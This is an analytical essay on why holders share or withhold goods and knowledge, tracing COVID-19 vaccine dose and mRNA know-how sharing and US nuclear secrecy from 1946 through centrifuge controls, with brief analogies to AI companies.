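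Between 1850 and 1875, some builders of iron furnaces in England's Cleveland district came closer to giving information to everyone. They published the furnace heights and temperatures that had worked best for them, where any competitor could read them. The economist Robert Allen, who found these records, called the practice "collective invention" and was puzzled that firms would do it. Von Hippel suspects that the firms held back the most valuable details, or published them only once they were no longer secret. If so, even these firms gave away mainly information that no longer gave them much advantage over competitors.

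### When sharing costs the holder little

Giving information away is safest when the recipient cannot use it against the giver or does not compete with the giver. Von Hippel found that electricity and gas companies, which serve different regions, shared know-how extensively. Advice between governments on treating cholera or storing grain is similarly safe. It makes the recipient a little richer and healthier, and perhaps a little stronger in the long run, but few governments would see that as a threat.

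The holder also loses little when the recipient would soon have the information anyway. Von Hippel thinks most industrial know-how is like this, because a competent engineer could work it out given time and money. In the sharing rule, b should then include only what the recipient gains by having the answer sooner or having a better one. Anyone can download an AI model a few months behind the best, so a company that refuses to answer a routine farming question withholds very little.

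Sometimes k is even below zero, because the holder gains when the recipient does. Competing chemical companies have shared knowledge of the dangers of dioxin, a poisonous by-product of their industry. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The two countries were rivals, but an accidental Soviet launch could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

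A company and its government may also lose different things in the same exchange. An AI company that sells to a foreign bank gains a customer, while its government may worry about what else the bank's country could do with the model. So the company may want to share when its government does not. For example, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to 70 more organisations, and the White House objected.

An AI advisor adds a further difficulty because anyone with access can ask it about both crops and software flaws. In the invented numbers above, the holder gains 4 from each crop question it answers and loses 45 from each question about a flaw. A holder that can tell the questions apart can keep answering those about crops and refuse the rest. Otherwise, it does better to refuse every question once more than about one in twelve concerns a flaw.

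## Did scarcity break the vaccine promises?

Vaccine doses can run short, but any number of factories can simultaneously use the knowledge of how to make them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries asked for both. If scarcity broke the promises, we would expect holders to have released doses once supply caught up and to have shared the know-how all along.

### How COVAX ended up at the back of the queue

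The main promise about doses came from COVAX, a scheme that the World Health Organization launched in April 2020 with two vaccine bodies, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. COVAX would buy vaccines in bulk for rich and poor countries, and 92 poorer ones would get theirs free or at a subsidised price. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021, enough for the most vulnerable fifth of the population in every participating country. It delivered about 910 million, according to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022). Governments donated 543 million of these. By the end of 2021, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than 75% in high- and upper-middle-income countries.

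Rich countries had ordered first, through advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before it is available. The United States and Britain made the first purchases in May 2020, according to *Vaccine Purchases*, a tracker from Duke University's Launch and Scale Speedometer. The campaign organisation ONE counted 48 deals signed by six rich buyers (counting the European Union as one) by February 2021, and four signed by COVAX. COVAX had to raise its money first, and it reached $2 billion only in November 2020. *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* (Sun and Sunder, 2024) puts rich countries' total orders at over 7 billion doses for 1.2 billion people, or nearly six each.

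A queue like this can leave the last buyer with nothing even if everyone honors their contracts. If a factory makes 100 million doses a month and rich countries have ordered the first 600 million, the next buyer waits six months, however urgent its need. COVAX couldn't tell its place in the queue because the companies kept their contracts secret. In November 2021 Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO adviser, demanded that the companies "show us the queue". He said that if they were filling orders by date, COVAX's turn would have come long before.

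COVAX was well placed with one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which had agreed to supply it with 1.1 billion doses. But in March 2021 a wave of infections hit India, and the government stopped exports. This delayed up to 90 million doses in March and April alone, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world*. Like the much richer countries that had bought up the other vaccines, India put its own people first.

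Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, thinks rich countries placed such large orders to insure themselves against vaccines that might fail. Shao points out that the doses last only three to six months, which makes them unsuitable for hoarding. Suppose a country needs 20 million doses and thinks each of five candidate vaccines has a 40% chance of working. If it orders 20 million doses of one, it has a 60% chance of getting nothing. If it orders 20 million of each, that chance falls to about 8%, but it ends up with 100 million doses if all five work. Rich countries ended up with surplus doses in a similar way, because more vaccines succeeded than they had expected. Insurance doesn't explain why governments then kept their orders, though. By mid-2021 they knew that several vaccines worked, but few released doses for vulnerable people abroad before offering them to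 healthy young adults at home.

### Late donations, often to friends

Governments with too many doses promised to donate some, but mostly waited until they had covered their own adults. By late September 2021, COVAX had received 18% of the roughly 785 million doses that wealthy countries had pledged. More than half of the 2021 donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of the year. By then Britain had delivered 22% of its pledge and the United States 43%, while Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered everything. The timing fits the scarcity view, since donors gave once they could easily spare the doses.

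Shortage is a weaker explanation for where the doses went. COVAX asked donors not to choose the recipients, so that doses could go where the need was greatest. But donors had chosen the recipients of 75% of the doses donated to COVAX by October 2021, according to Gavi figures that de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng cite from *The Lancet*. Russia, India and China gave nothing through COVAX and donated to neighbours or allies. Portugal sent 36% of its donations directly to former colonies. Paraguay's foreign ministry said that China had offered the country doses if it broke off relations with Taiwan. Danish journalists reported that Rwanda turned down 250,000 doses from Denmark, which wanted it to take in asylum seekers.

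These governments were using doses to gain goodwill or concessions, which the sharing rule represents as a larger return, g, from some recipients than from others. They could do this only because doses were short. If every country could have bought what it needed, donors would have gained much less from a free shipment.

Contracts also delayed the donation of some surplus doses. *Vanity Fair* obtained American contracts with Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson that barred the government from using the doses outside the United States. The government and the companies had to renegotiate them before any dose could go abroad, partly to settle who would pay if a vaccine injured someone. The European Union needed six months or more to agree on donation terms with some manufacturers, and Moderna did not accept terms for donating 70 million doses through COVAX until mid-November 2021.

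### What happened when supply overtook demand

The shortage ended in 2022. COVAX had delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses by the end of that year, about 90% of them to lower-income countries, according to Gavi. It delivered 910 million of those in 2021 and almost a billion in 2022. In June 2022, *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022), whose three authors were connected with UNICEF, which handled COVAX's deliveries, already described "significant oversupply".

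By then fewer people wanted the vaccine. Thornton and colleagues mention that many had gained some immunity from infection, that people were tired of the pandemic, and that the vaccines only partly prevented the virus from spreading. Some countries wanted one brand and had been sent another. Many countries had also ordered through several channels because they couldn't tell which would deliver, and then received more than they could use.

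Other limits had shown up in 2021, as soon as deliveries grew. The head of the WHO said that two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sent back more than a million doses that it couldn't use in time. East Timor had to destroy some because they had expired or because it lacked freezers, and a health official in Somalia said that COVAX had sent vaccine without syringes. A country can't use a shipment without refrigerators, nurses and some notice, and sending more doses doesn't provide them.

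The scarcity view is right that a larger supply got doses moving. But 2022 is a weaker test than it seems, because doses lost most of their value to the holders just as they became plentiful. A government with millions of doses about to expire has no shortage and no advantage to protect, so under either view we would expect it to give them away. Separating the two views requires a case where the good stayed valuable to its holder and sharing would not have used it up.

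### What companies put into the technology pool

The know-how for making the vaccines comes close to this. In May 2020 the WHO, Costa Rica and other countries set up the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). Companies and institutes were to license their patents, data and know-how to the pool, so that manufacturers anywhere could make the product. About 30 countries supported it, but no member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, joined.

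By the end of 2021, no major company had licensed anything through C-TAP. The first contributor was a public body, the Spanish National Research Council, which shared an antibody test in November 2021, Health Policy Watch reported. The US National Institutes of Health followed with two licences for early-stage vaccines, treatments and tests. In August 2023 the WHO announced three more licences, bringing the total to six (Medical Xpress, 2023). They covered a Spanish vaccine prototype, a Chilean antibody test and a vaccine from Medigen, a company in Taiwan. Medigen was the first private company to contribute, more than three years after the pool opened.

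Even some of these licences left out part of what a manufacturer would need. The licence for the Spanish prototype excludes any know-how held by the company Biofabri, according to the vaccine's page on the website of the Medicines Patent Pool, a Geneva organisation that negotiates such licences.

Public institutes and one smaller company shared technology through C-TAP, but the makers of the bestselling vaccines did not. The advantage view predicts this, because a public institute has few sales to lose. But C-TAP was voluntary, and companies may have stayed out because they thought it was a poor way to transfer technology. Their response to a more practical request is better evidence of their reasons.

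### The hub that had to work out the recipe

In June 2021 the WHO chose a group in South Africa as the hub of a programme to spread mRNA technology. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would learn to make such a vaccine and then teach manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. Biovac, a vaccine company partly owned by the South African government, would adapt the method for large-scale production.

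For *'Our project, your problem?'* (2024), Herder, Benavides and Habibi read the programme's contracts and interviewed 35 people, most of them involved in it. They found that the group had originally budgeted on the assumption that an established manufacturer would teach it. Pfizer, its partner BioNTech, Moderna and the German company CureVac all declined. "They didn't even want to talk," said Petro Terblanche, Afrigen's chief executive.

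Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. This temporarily removed the threat of a lawsuit, but a patent doesn't contain everything a manufacturer needs to know. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in May 2021 that anyone starting from scratch would have to work out how to make mRNA, "which is not in our patents". Noubar Afeyan, the chairman, said Moderna had no plans to share the recipe and that the most reliable way to make good vaccines quickly was for Moderna to make them. Both statements appear in an article by Global Citizen, a group that was campaigning for Moderna to share.

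Afrigen therefore took the genetic sequence and the list of fats in Moderna's vaccine from published information. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand used public data to design the ring of DNA that serves as a template for the mRNA. Many people had told Afrigen that wrapping the mRNA in tiny particles of fat would be very difficult. The company bought a machine from a Canadian firm to do this, and its scientific director, Caryn Fenner, later wondered what all the hype had been about.

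Within six months of being chosen, Afrigen had made its own vaccine at laboratory scale. The NIH, which had helped to develop Moderna's vaccine, signed an agreement with Afrigen in March 2022, shared knowledge with the company and trained its scientists. But Terblanche told Health Policy Watch that approval could take another three years without Moderna's help. Afrigen might have needed shorter trials if it had been able to show that its vaccine was equivalent to Moderna's.

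### The hub in 2026

Afrigen's COVID-19 vaccine never reached the market. It did well in a safety study in 2025, but the programme has since stopped clinical development, according to the Medicines Patent Pool, which runs the programme with the WHO. The programme is now using the method to develop vaccines for other diseases, such as tuberculosis and HIV.

In May 2026 South Africa's regulator certified Afrigen to make material for early clinical trials, the first such certificate for an African facility (Cullinan, 2026, *‘Failure was Never an Option’*). Teaching the programme's other partners has gone more slowly than planned. *WHO, others plan mRNA vaccine production facilities in 10 countries by 2030*, in The Guardian Nigeria, gave an earlier timetable in which every partner would demonstrate the technology at its own site by December 2026. By October, four had done so, with three more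 due by the end of the year and six by mid-2027. The programme also hasn't fully secured the €25 million it needs for 2027 to 2030, and its members have to find governments willing to buy products that will probably cost more than those of the big companies.

Biovac has better prospects with an older kind of vaccine. In November 2026 it announced a €75 million loan from the European Union's investment bank towards a new plant that could make about 150 million doses a year. *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (Imray, 2026) reports that Africa needs more than a billion doses a year and makes about 1% of them. The plant's products would include a cholera vaccine based on technology from the International Vaccine Institute, a non-profit research organisation in South Korea. The institute doesn't sell vaccines, so it has no market to protect, and it shared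 its technology with Biovac, which had been unable to get Moderna's.

### Were the companies too busy to teach?

The companies' reply, if true, would mean that know-how was scarce after all. To transfer vaccine production, a manufacturer's engineers have to train the new staff, partly in tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The new factory also needs equipment, materials and a regulator's approval. Bancel said that Moderna was a small company, "limited in our capacity to help" and focused on expanding its own production. Pfizer's chief executive said that the main limit on output was the supply of materials, which a new factory would have needed too.

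The companies' reply has some merit. Before COVID-19, the WHO had run a similar programme for influenza vaccines and sent retired experts to teach at one factory after another. Martin Friede, who coordinated the WHO's vaccine research, recalled that the experts "got very tired". An engineer's time is rival, like the adding lesson in Romer's example. The table splits a vaccine technology into parts because the reply applies to only some of them.

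| Part of the technology | Would sharing it leave the company with less? | What the hub got |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use patents | No | Moderna's pledge, for the length of the pandemic |
| Written instructions for production | No | None from the companies; it designed its own process |
| Training by experienced staff | Yes, their time | None from the companies; some from the NIH |
| Plant, equipment and materials | Yes | What it could buy with donors' money |

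A shortage of engineers explains why a company might refuse to send any, but not why it would withhold the written instructions. The companies could argue that instructions without training might lead to a bad vaccine, which would harm patients and reduce trust in mRNA vaccines generally. But Afrigen was going to make the vaccine anyway, and correct instructions would probably have made it safer.

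Moderna also found the staff to transfer its technology when it wanted to. Global Citizen cites Tom Frieden, a former head of the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as saying that Moderna transferred its process to Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, in six months in 2020. Frieden thought later transfers should go faster. Moderna was smaller and busier in 2020 than when it turned down the hub, but the engineers' time paid for itself because Lonza was going to make doses for Moderna to sell. Lonza was also an experienced manufacturer, and a transfer to Afrigen would surely have taken longer. Still, the hub's design kept the burden on the companies low, because they would have had to teach only one site, which would then have taught the rest.

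AstraZeneca's licence to the Serum Institute shows that a company could transfer a vaccine to a poorer country on a very large scale. The Serum Institute made hundreds of millions of doses and sold them to COVAX for about $3 each. *Which roads lead to access?* (2024) found that only about 19% of the doses AstraZeneca committed went to high-income countries, compared with 67% for Pfizer and BioNTech and 80% for Moderna. This was partly because AstraZeneca's agreements obliged it to charge affordable prices, including through the Serum Institute. Abbott (2023), in *Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines*, considers this the clearest sign that funders can widen access by attaching conditions to their money.

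The comparison is imperfect, because AstraZeneca's vaccine used a different technology and the Serum Institute was already a huge manufacturer. The licence was also exclusive in some territories, which left COVAX without another source when India stopped exports. If AstraZeneca had licensed several more manufacturers in other countries, one government's ban would have done less damage.

A Brazilian case is harder for the companies to explain by a lack of skill at the receiving end. Bio-Manguinhos, a state-owned manufacturer with long experience, had adopted AstraZeneca's technology and wanted to make an mRNA vaccine from start to finish. Its former head of vaccine innovation told Herder and colleagues that Moderna wouldn't speak to it and that Pfizer offered only to let it put finished vaccine into vials. This is one side's account.

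None of this proves that sharing the know-how would have produced many more doses in 2021. Abbott examined ten developers, found that more companies had failed than succeeded, and concluded that there isn't enough solid evidence to say whether waiving patents and trade secrets would have sped up production. If Moderna had started teaching Afrigen in June 2021 and needed a year, twice as long as it took with Lonza, it would have finished in mid-2022, when the world already had too much vaccine.

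### Whose advantage was at stake?

The advantage view covers both firms that fear competitors and states that fear rivals. In the case of the mRNA recipe, the evidence points mostly to the firms. The same process can produce vaccines for other diseases, and the hub's partners are now working on products for illnesses from dengue to cancer, so a company that taught them in 2021 might later have had to compete with them. Moderna is unlikely to have worried about losing customers in the poorest countries, since by late 2021 it had delivered over 430 million of its 442 million doses to high-income countries and had sold none to low-income ones. No company gave fear of competition as its reason, though VOV World reported that Moderna and Pfizer declined mainly over intellectual property. Afrigen also had little know-how to offer in return, like a newcomer among von Hippel's steel mills.

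The American government wanted more sharing than Moderna did. President Biden's officials pressed the company to license its technology to manufacturers that could supply other countries, and reminded it of the $10 billion it had received from taxpayers. In May 2021 the United States also backed a proposal by India and South Africa to let countries suspend patents and other protections on COVID-19 products. American government scientists trained Afrigen's scientists too. The government would not have done these things if it had feared a South African advance in biotechnology.

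But rich governments didn't force the companies to share, although Sun and Sunder argue that they had the legal power to do so. Germany opposed the patent proposal. Economists expected BioNTech, a German company, to add 0.5% to the country's output in 2021, which de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng think may partly explain Germany's position. One interviewee told Herder and colleagues that rich countries supported teaching poorer ones to make mRNA vaccines but preferred to withhold the more advanced inputs, such as new fat particles. A single interview is thin evidence of a policy, but it suggests that governments wanted to protect their industries, a milder motive than fear of an enemy.

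The poorer countries' own institutions also held back some know-how. Manufacturers that the hub teaches must share their inventions with the programme free of charge, while South African university researchers may earn royalties on theirs. A project manager at Bio-Manguinhos, a Brazilian manufacturer, called it an "injustice" that profit-making companies elsewhere would get technology Brazil had paid for and give nothing in return. Bio-Manguinhos had not signed the sharing agreement by March 2024. A South African official said scientists found it hard to give away an invention they had spent 20 years on.

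### How much scarcity explains

Scarcity explains why COVAX had to wait for doses, but only partly why it came last. People received 9.25 billion doses worldwide in 2021, so COVAX's 2 billion would have been less than a quarter of the total. By the end of June, rich countries had 90% of the doses they needed for their health workers and elderly people, while low-income countries had 12%. Governments could have let the most vulnerable people in every country go first and still vaccinated many healthy adults at home that year. They chose to cover their own populations, and a government can make that choice simply because it cares more about its own voters, even without any rivalry with other countries.

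Scarcity explains less of the failure to share know-how. It accounts for some of the reluctance to lend engineers, and a shortage of materials and approved factories would have limited the hub's production anyway. But it doesn't explain why companies kept written instructions from Afrigen or turned away an experienced manufacturer in Brazil. Commercial advantage explains these refusals better. They left poorer countries dependent on the same companies for mRNA vaccines, even in 2022, when those countries could get plenty of doses.

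AI companies could follow the vaccine makers by selling answers to any country that pays and keeping the model weights and training methods to themselves. If they do, more compute will make answers easier to get, but no country will depend less on the companies that provide them.

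## Which nuclear knowledge was withheld, and from whom?

Companies kept the mRNA recipe from the South African hub even though the American government wanted more sharing. With nuclear technology, governments did most of the withholding. The United States wrote its rules into a series of laws, so we can see what it would share and with whom.

### Scarce material and copyable knowledge

Reactors and nuclear weapons both need fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. The two main kinds are plutonium, which forms inside reactors, and enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90% for a typical bomb.

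Sharing fissile material leaves a country with less of it, and it was very scarce in the 1940s. Knowledge of how to make and use it can be shared without being used up, and even one measurement, short enough to send in a letter, could be very valuable. As Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, scientists in the United States feared a German bomb and began to hold back their own papers in 1940. One of these papers reported that graphite was excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists also measured graphite but got the wrong answer. Partly because they lacked the withheld result, they turned to heavy water and never had enough of it for key experiments.

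### Restricted Data and the break with Britain

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put both nuclear material and nuclear knowledge under government control. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of all fissile material in the country and made private exports illegal. It classed as Restricted Data "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to generate power.

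Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is "born classified", as Quist explains. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone discovers it, even if that person has nothing to do with the government. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who passed it on "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" could go to prison for 20 years.

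Congress had considered a looser rule. The first draft of the Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but the two proved hard to separate. In early 1946 Americans also learned that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic information in the United States and Canada.

In the Act, the United States promised to exchange knowledge of industrial uses "on a reciprocal basis" once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. It could not share this knowledge with any country until Congress declared that such safeguards existed. A later version of this condition is still in the U.S. Code, and the United States has shared this knowledge through exceptions to it.

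The Act made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to cooperate in nine areas, such as health and safety and low-power reactors. But according to an internal review circulated with the *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* in December 1953, only six of the nine areas were active, and the three countries had added no new ones. American officials wouldn't discuss weapons, the plants that made material for them, or even the basic metallurgy of plutonium. Britain had already tested its own bomb in October 1952.

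The United States shared other military secrets with Britain much more freely. Lay's report describes "almost unrestricted disclosures" to Britain and Canada, including research on new non-nuclear weapons. So the nuclear ban did not reflect a general distrust of Britain.

### Exceptions for countries with something to offer

Congress made the first exception because the United States wanted something. In 1951 the AEC needed to exchange information with Canada on processing uranium, and it doubted that the 1946 Act allowed this. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the AEC share Restricted Data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissile material, but it made every exchange slow:

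1. The AEC's commissioners had to agree unanimously that the exchange would help American security.
2. The NSC had to give a written recommendation.
3. The president had to approve the exchange in writing.
4. A congressional committee had to have 30 days' notice while Congress was in session.

Weapon designs still could not be shared. Two years later, according to Lay's report, only two exchanges had gone ahead, one with Canada and one with Britain.

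The United States also shared nuclear knowledge to get uranium ore. It was short of ore in the early 1950s, so it gave supplying countries geological data and methods for extracting uranium, though only the methods that suited their own ore. In the sharing rule, the ore raised g, what the holder gets in return.

Belgium, which controlled the Congo's mines, had obtained a larger promise. If the United States and Britain ever used its ore to produce commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". By 1953 American officials still didn't know whether US law allowed them to give Belgium the information it would need.

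### The complaint that secrecy backfired

In March 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers discussed how secrecy was harming the United States. The minutes of the *Thirty-fourth Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1953) record an unnamed speaker's complaint that American policy was "forcing the development of atomic energy technologies in other countries". According to the same passage, this weakened the American position in bargaining for ore.

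Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, said that the Belgians were turning to Norway for heavy water and to France for know-how. One official had opposed exchanging information with Canada about a flat type of fuel element. The physicist Eugene Wigner pointed out that Canadians had developed it. Dean thought Congress might give the AEC broad discretion to deal with other countries, but Isidor Rabi, the committee's chairman, replied that the times were unfavorable.

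The complaint is convincing about reactors, since a country that could learn from France or Norway had less need of the United States. It is harder to judge for weapons. Britain had a bomb about six years after the 1946 Act, but it might have built one even with full American cooperation, because it wanted weapons under its own control. Secrecy hurt Britain mainly by making it spend time and money rediscovering what Americans already knew.

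In December 1953 the NSC decided to tell selected allies more about what nuclear weapons did, how the United States might use them in a war and what the Soviet Union was thought to have. It withheld how to design or make the weapons and how many the United States had. The NSC assumed that "the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union" from allies would be very high. Lay's report also says that controls on material and equipment were "more dependable than controls over information and ideas". A government can count the fuel it supplies to a foreign reactor and ask for it back, but it can't recover information it has shared.

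### Atoms for Peace and reactor knowledge

Five days after the NSC adopted this policy, President Eisenhower offered to share some of the material. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would use them to bring electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

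Fissile material was still valuable, but giving some away could help the United States against the Soviet Union. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, Eisenhower liked the plan partly because the United States had far more of the material. In a made-up example, if one country has 1,000 kilograms and its rival has 200, a contribution of 100 kilograms from each takes a tenth of the first country's stock and half of its rival's. Eisenhower hoped such contributions would keep the Soviet Union from building enough bombs for a decisive attack.

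Congress then made it easier to share knowledge. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the president could let the AEC share Restricted Data on reactors, the production of fissile material and peaceful uses with any country that signed an agreement for cooperation. The Defense Department could give allies some information for planning and training, but neither agency could share important details of weapon design.

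In 1955 governments presented their peaceful nuclear technology at a Geneva conference proposed by the United States. The Americans exhibited a small research reactor. The French went further and, according to the lecture notes, shared all they knew about extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is a step towards a bomb as well as a way to recover fuel. The notes argue that the French disclosure helped turn Atoms for Peace into a programme that assisted India, Pakistan, Israel and others in trying to make weapons. It is hard to say how much the conference helped any of them, because several also got reactors or training from abroad.

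Reactor knowledge was becoming hard to keep secret. Lay's report describes a trend towards openness two years before Geneva. The AEC had already published some research reactor designs, and American companies needed information to build power plants. Other countries were learning on their own, as the advisers had complained. By 1955 the United States was giving up an advantage in reactors that it would probably have lost within a few years anyway.

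### Weapon designs for allies that already had weapons

In July 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs for the first time since the war. The rule is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. It lets the president authorise an exchange of weapon data with a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The country must also need the data to improve its weapons and must contribute materially to the common defence.

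Britain qualified because it had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Britain and the United States signed an agreement the day after the amendment became law. Britain could therefore get American designs only once it knew how to make its own and needed them less.

This fits the sharing rule. A country that already has the bomb gains less from a better design than a country that has none, so b is smaller. It also has designs of its own to trade, much as von Hippel's steel mills had know-how to trade, so g is larger. An ally without a weapons programme had no designs to offer, and the law gave it no way to obtain one.

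### Why the centrifuge depended on know-how

Around 1960 American officials began asking other countries to keep their nuclear knowledge secret too. They were worried about the gas centrifuge, a cheaper machine for enriching uranium.

The United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous plants and hundreds of megawatts of power or more. In a centrifuge, a gas made from uranium spins at very high speed. Molecules containing the heavier isotope, uranium-238, move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant connects many centrifuges in a cascade to enrich the uranium further. An Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) official told Congress that 10,000 centrifuges could make reactor fuel, or bomb material after "changing the plumbing". *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), which draws on declassified documents, describes a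 1960 study in which Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need only about four megawatts, which would make it easier to hide.

The United States got some of its centrifuge knowledge from a scientist the Soviet Union had captured. American engineers had given up on centrifuges during World War II because the machines kept breaking down. Captured German and Austrian scientists then solved many of the problems in the Soviet Union. One of them, Gernot Zippe, returned home, and in 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to come to the University of Virginia and repeat his Soviet work. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people built on his design and had a working cascade within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

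West Germany and the Netherlands were also developing centrifuges, to make their own reactor fuel, and had not classified the work. In December 1959 Marshall (1959), the AEC's head of classification, warned in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that an "unfriendly nation" could use such a machine in a weapons programme. Marshall was thinking of China, and expected it to lack diffusion technology for many years. But China was already building a diffusion plant, so American secrecy had not kept it from enrichment.

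In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy about new centrifuge research. Britain had already classified its own. The Germans agreed more readily than the Americans expected, but they feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which their treaties forbade. They also said German law would not let them classify information that the British or Dutch left open, so any one country could end the secrecy for all of them. West Germany announced its decision in October 1960, and the Netherlands followed in early 1961.

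American officials had also considered working through Euratom, the European atomic energy community, but this might have given France access. Although France was an ally and had tested its first bomb in February 1960, the AEC had not approved the French atomic energy agency's security, so France could still be denied access.

By then German scientists had published a good deal about how gas flows in a centrifuge and how to connect the machines. Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch project, thought secrecy could still work because the scientists had not released the technical know-how, which might be the "key". British officials were less sure, because they thought the published information might be enough to build an inefficient plant that could still make bomb material.

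Brazil acquired centrifuges but, according to American officials, did not know how to copy them. In 1954 the United States stopped a German company from selling Brazil three centrifuges, but Brazil obtained them a few years later. When American officials briefed Congress in August 1960, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of copying something it had bought. Marshall, one of the officials, said Brazil could not copy them because of a "lack of knowledge". Another official added that, at that rate, Brazil would need many years to make enough material for one bomb.

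Know-how therefore mattered more here than fissile material, because a country that can build centrifuges can enrich natural uranium for as long as it can find any, rather than having only the enriched uranium a supplier sends. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how much time some knowledge of American work would save a country that wanted enough uranium for a bomb. The countries in the table are the study's examples.

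| Country's level of industry | Without American knowledge | With some American knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (Sweden, Japan, West Germany) | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited (Brazil, India, Israel) | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little (Egypt, Peru, Pakistan) | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These figures are rough, and in 1960 the same contractor had thought an advanced country would need only five years. Still, the figures suggest that secrecy would delay an industrial country by two or three years and might stop a poorer one altogether. The American government therefore restricted access to centrifuge technology. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 people had been cleared for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons information.

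The secret lasted until the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a plant in the Netherlands. Pakistan then built its own plant, and Khan's network later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea. The designs weren't enough, since Khan also had to buy equipment secretly in many countries. But Pakistan, one of the countries Union Carbide thought could not succeed alone, succeeded after getting foreign know-how and equipment.

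Kemp (2014) doubts that such secrecy can still achieve much, arguing in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build a simple centrifuge of 1960s design, even without foreign help. According to MIT News, the study also found that today's controls would not have stopped earlier centrifuge programmes. The example of the small Union Carbide team gives Kemp some support, though the team had Zippe's results and the resources of a large American company. If Kemp is right, secrecy about the simple machine now protects very little, but secrecy about faster and more efficient ones can still protect their owners from competition and slow down others.

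### Selling a plant that the buyer cannot copy

After India's nuclear test in 1974, several exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws.

In an early version of its guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to apply its conditions to knowledge as well as equipment. A country that bought an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent, either in that plant or in "any facility based on such technology". A buyer that used what it learned from the first plant to build a second would still be bound by its promise, although the supplier might struggle to find out about the second plant.

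The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, publishes the group's guidelines. In the earlier version (IAEA, 2003), suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants and technology. The later version (IAEA, 2011) has more specific criteria. For example, the buyer must follow the guidelines for its own exports and must not be in serious breach of its inspection agreement.

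Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's current *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), a supplier of established enrichment technology should avoid, as far as practicable, sharing the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment. It should also seek conditions that prevent the buyer from replicating the plant. People in the industry call this a "black box" arrangement. The supplier can still explain what the buyer needs to know to run the plant safely and satisfy its regulators.

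Such a plant gives the buyer enriched uranium but not the ability to build another plant. If the buyer wants to expand, or if many centrifuges fail, it has to go back to the supplier. AI companies do something similar with hosted access, keeping the model on their own computers and sending the user only answers. The nuclear buyer is somewhat more secure, because the plant is on its own territory and the supplier can't simply switch it off.

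### Did plentiful uranium loosen the controls?

The United States guarded its nuclear knowledge as well as its fissile material, which is evidence against the scarcity view. Scarcity could still have mattered indirectly, if governments guarded the knowledge because the material was scarce. In that case, we would expect controls on the knowledge to have loosened as uranium became easier to get.

| Period | Uranium | Reactor knowledge | Enrichment knowledge |
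|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1953 | The United States seeks foreign ore | Mostly secret | Secret in the United States |
| 1954–1959 | Supply grows, and the United States offers fuel abroad | Largely released | Mostly secret in the United States, but open in West Germany and the Netherlands |
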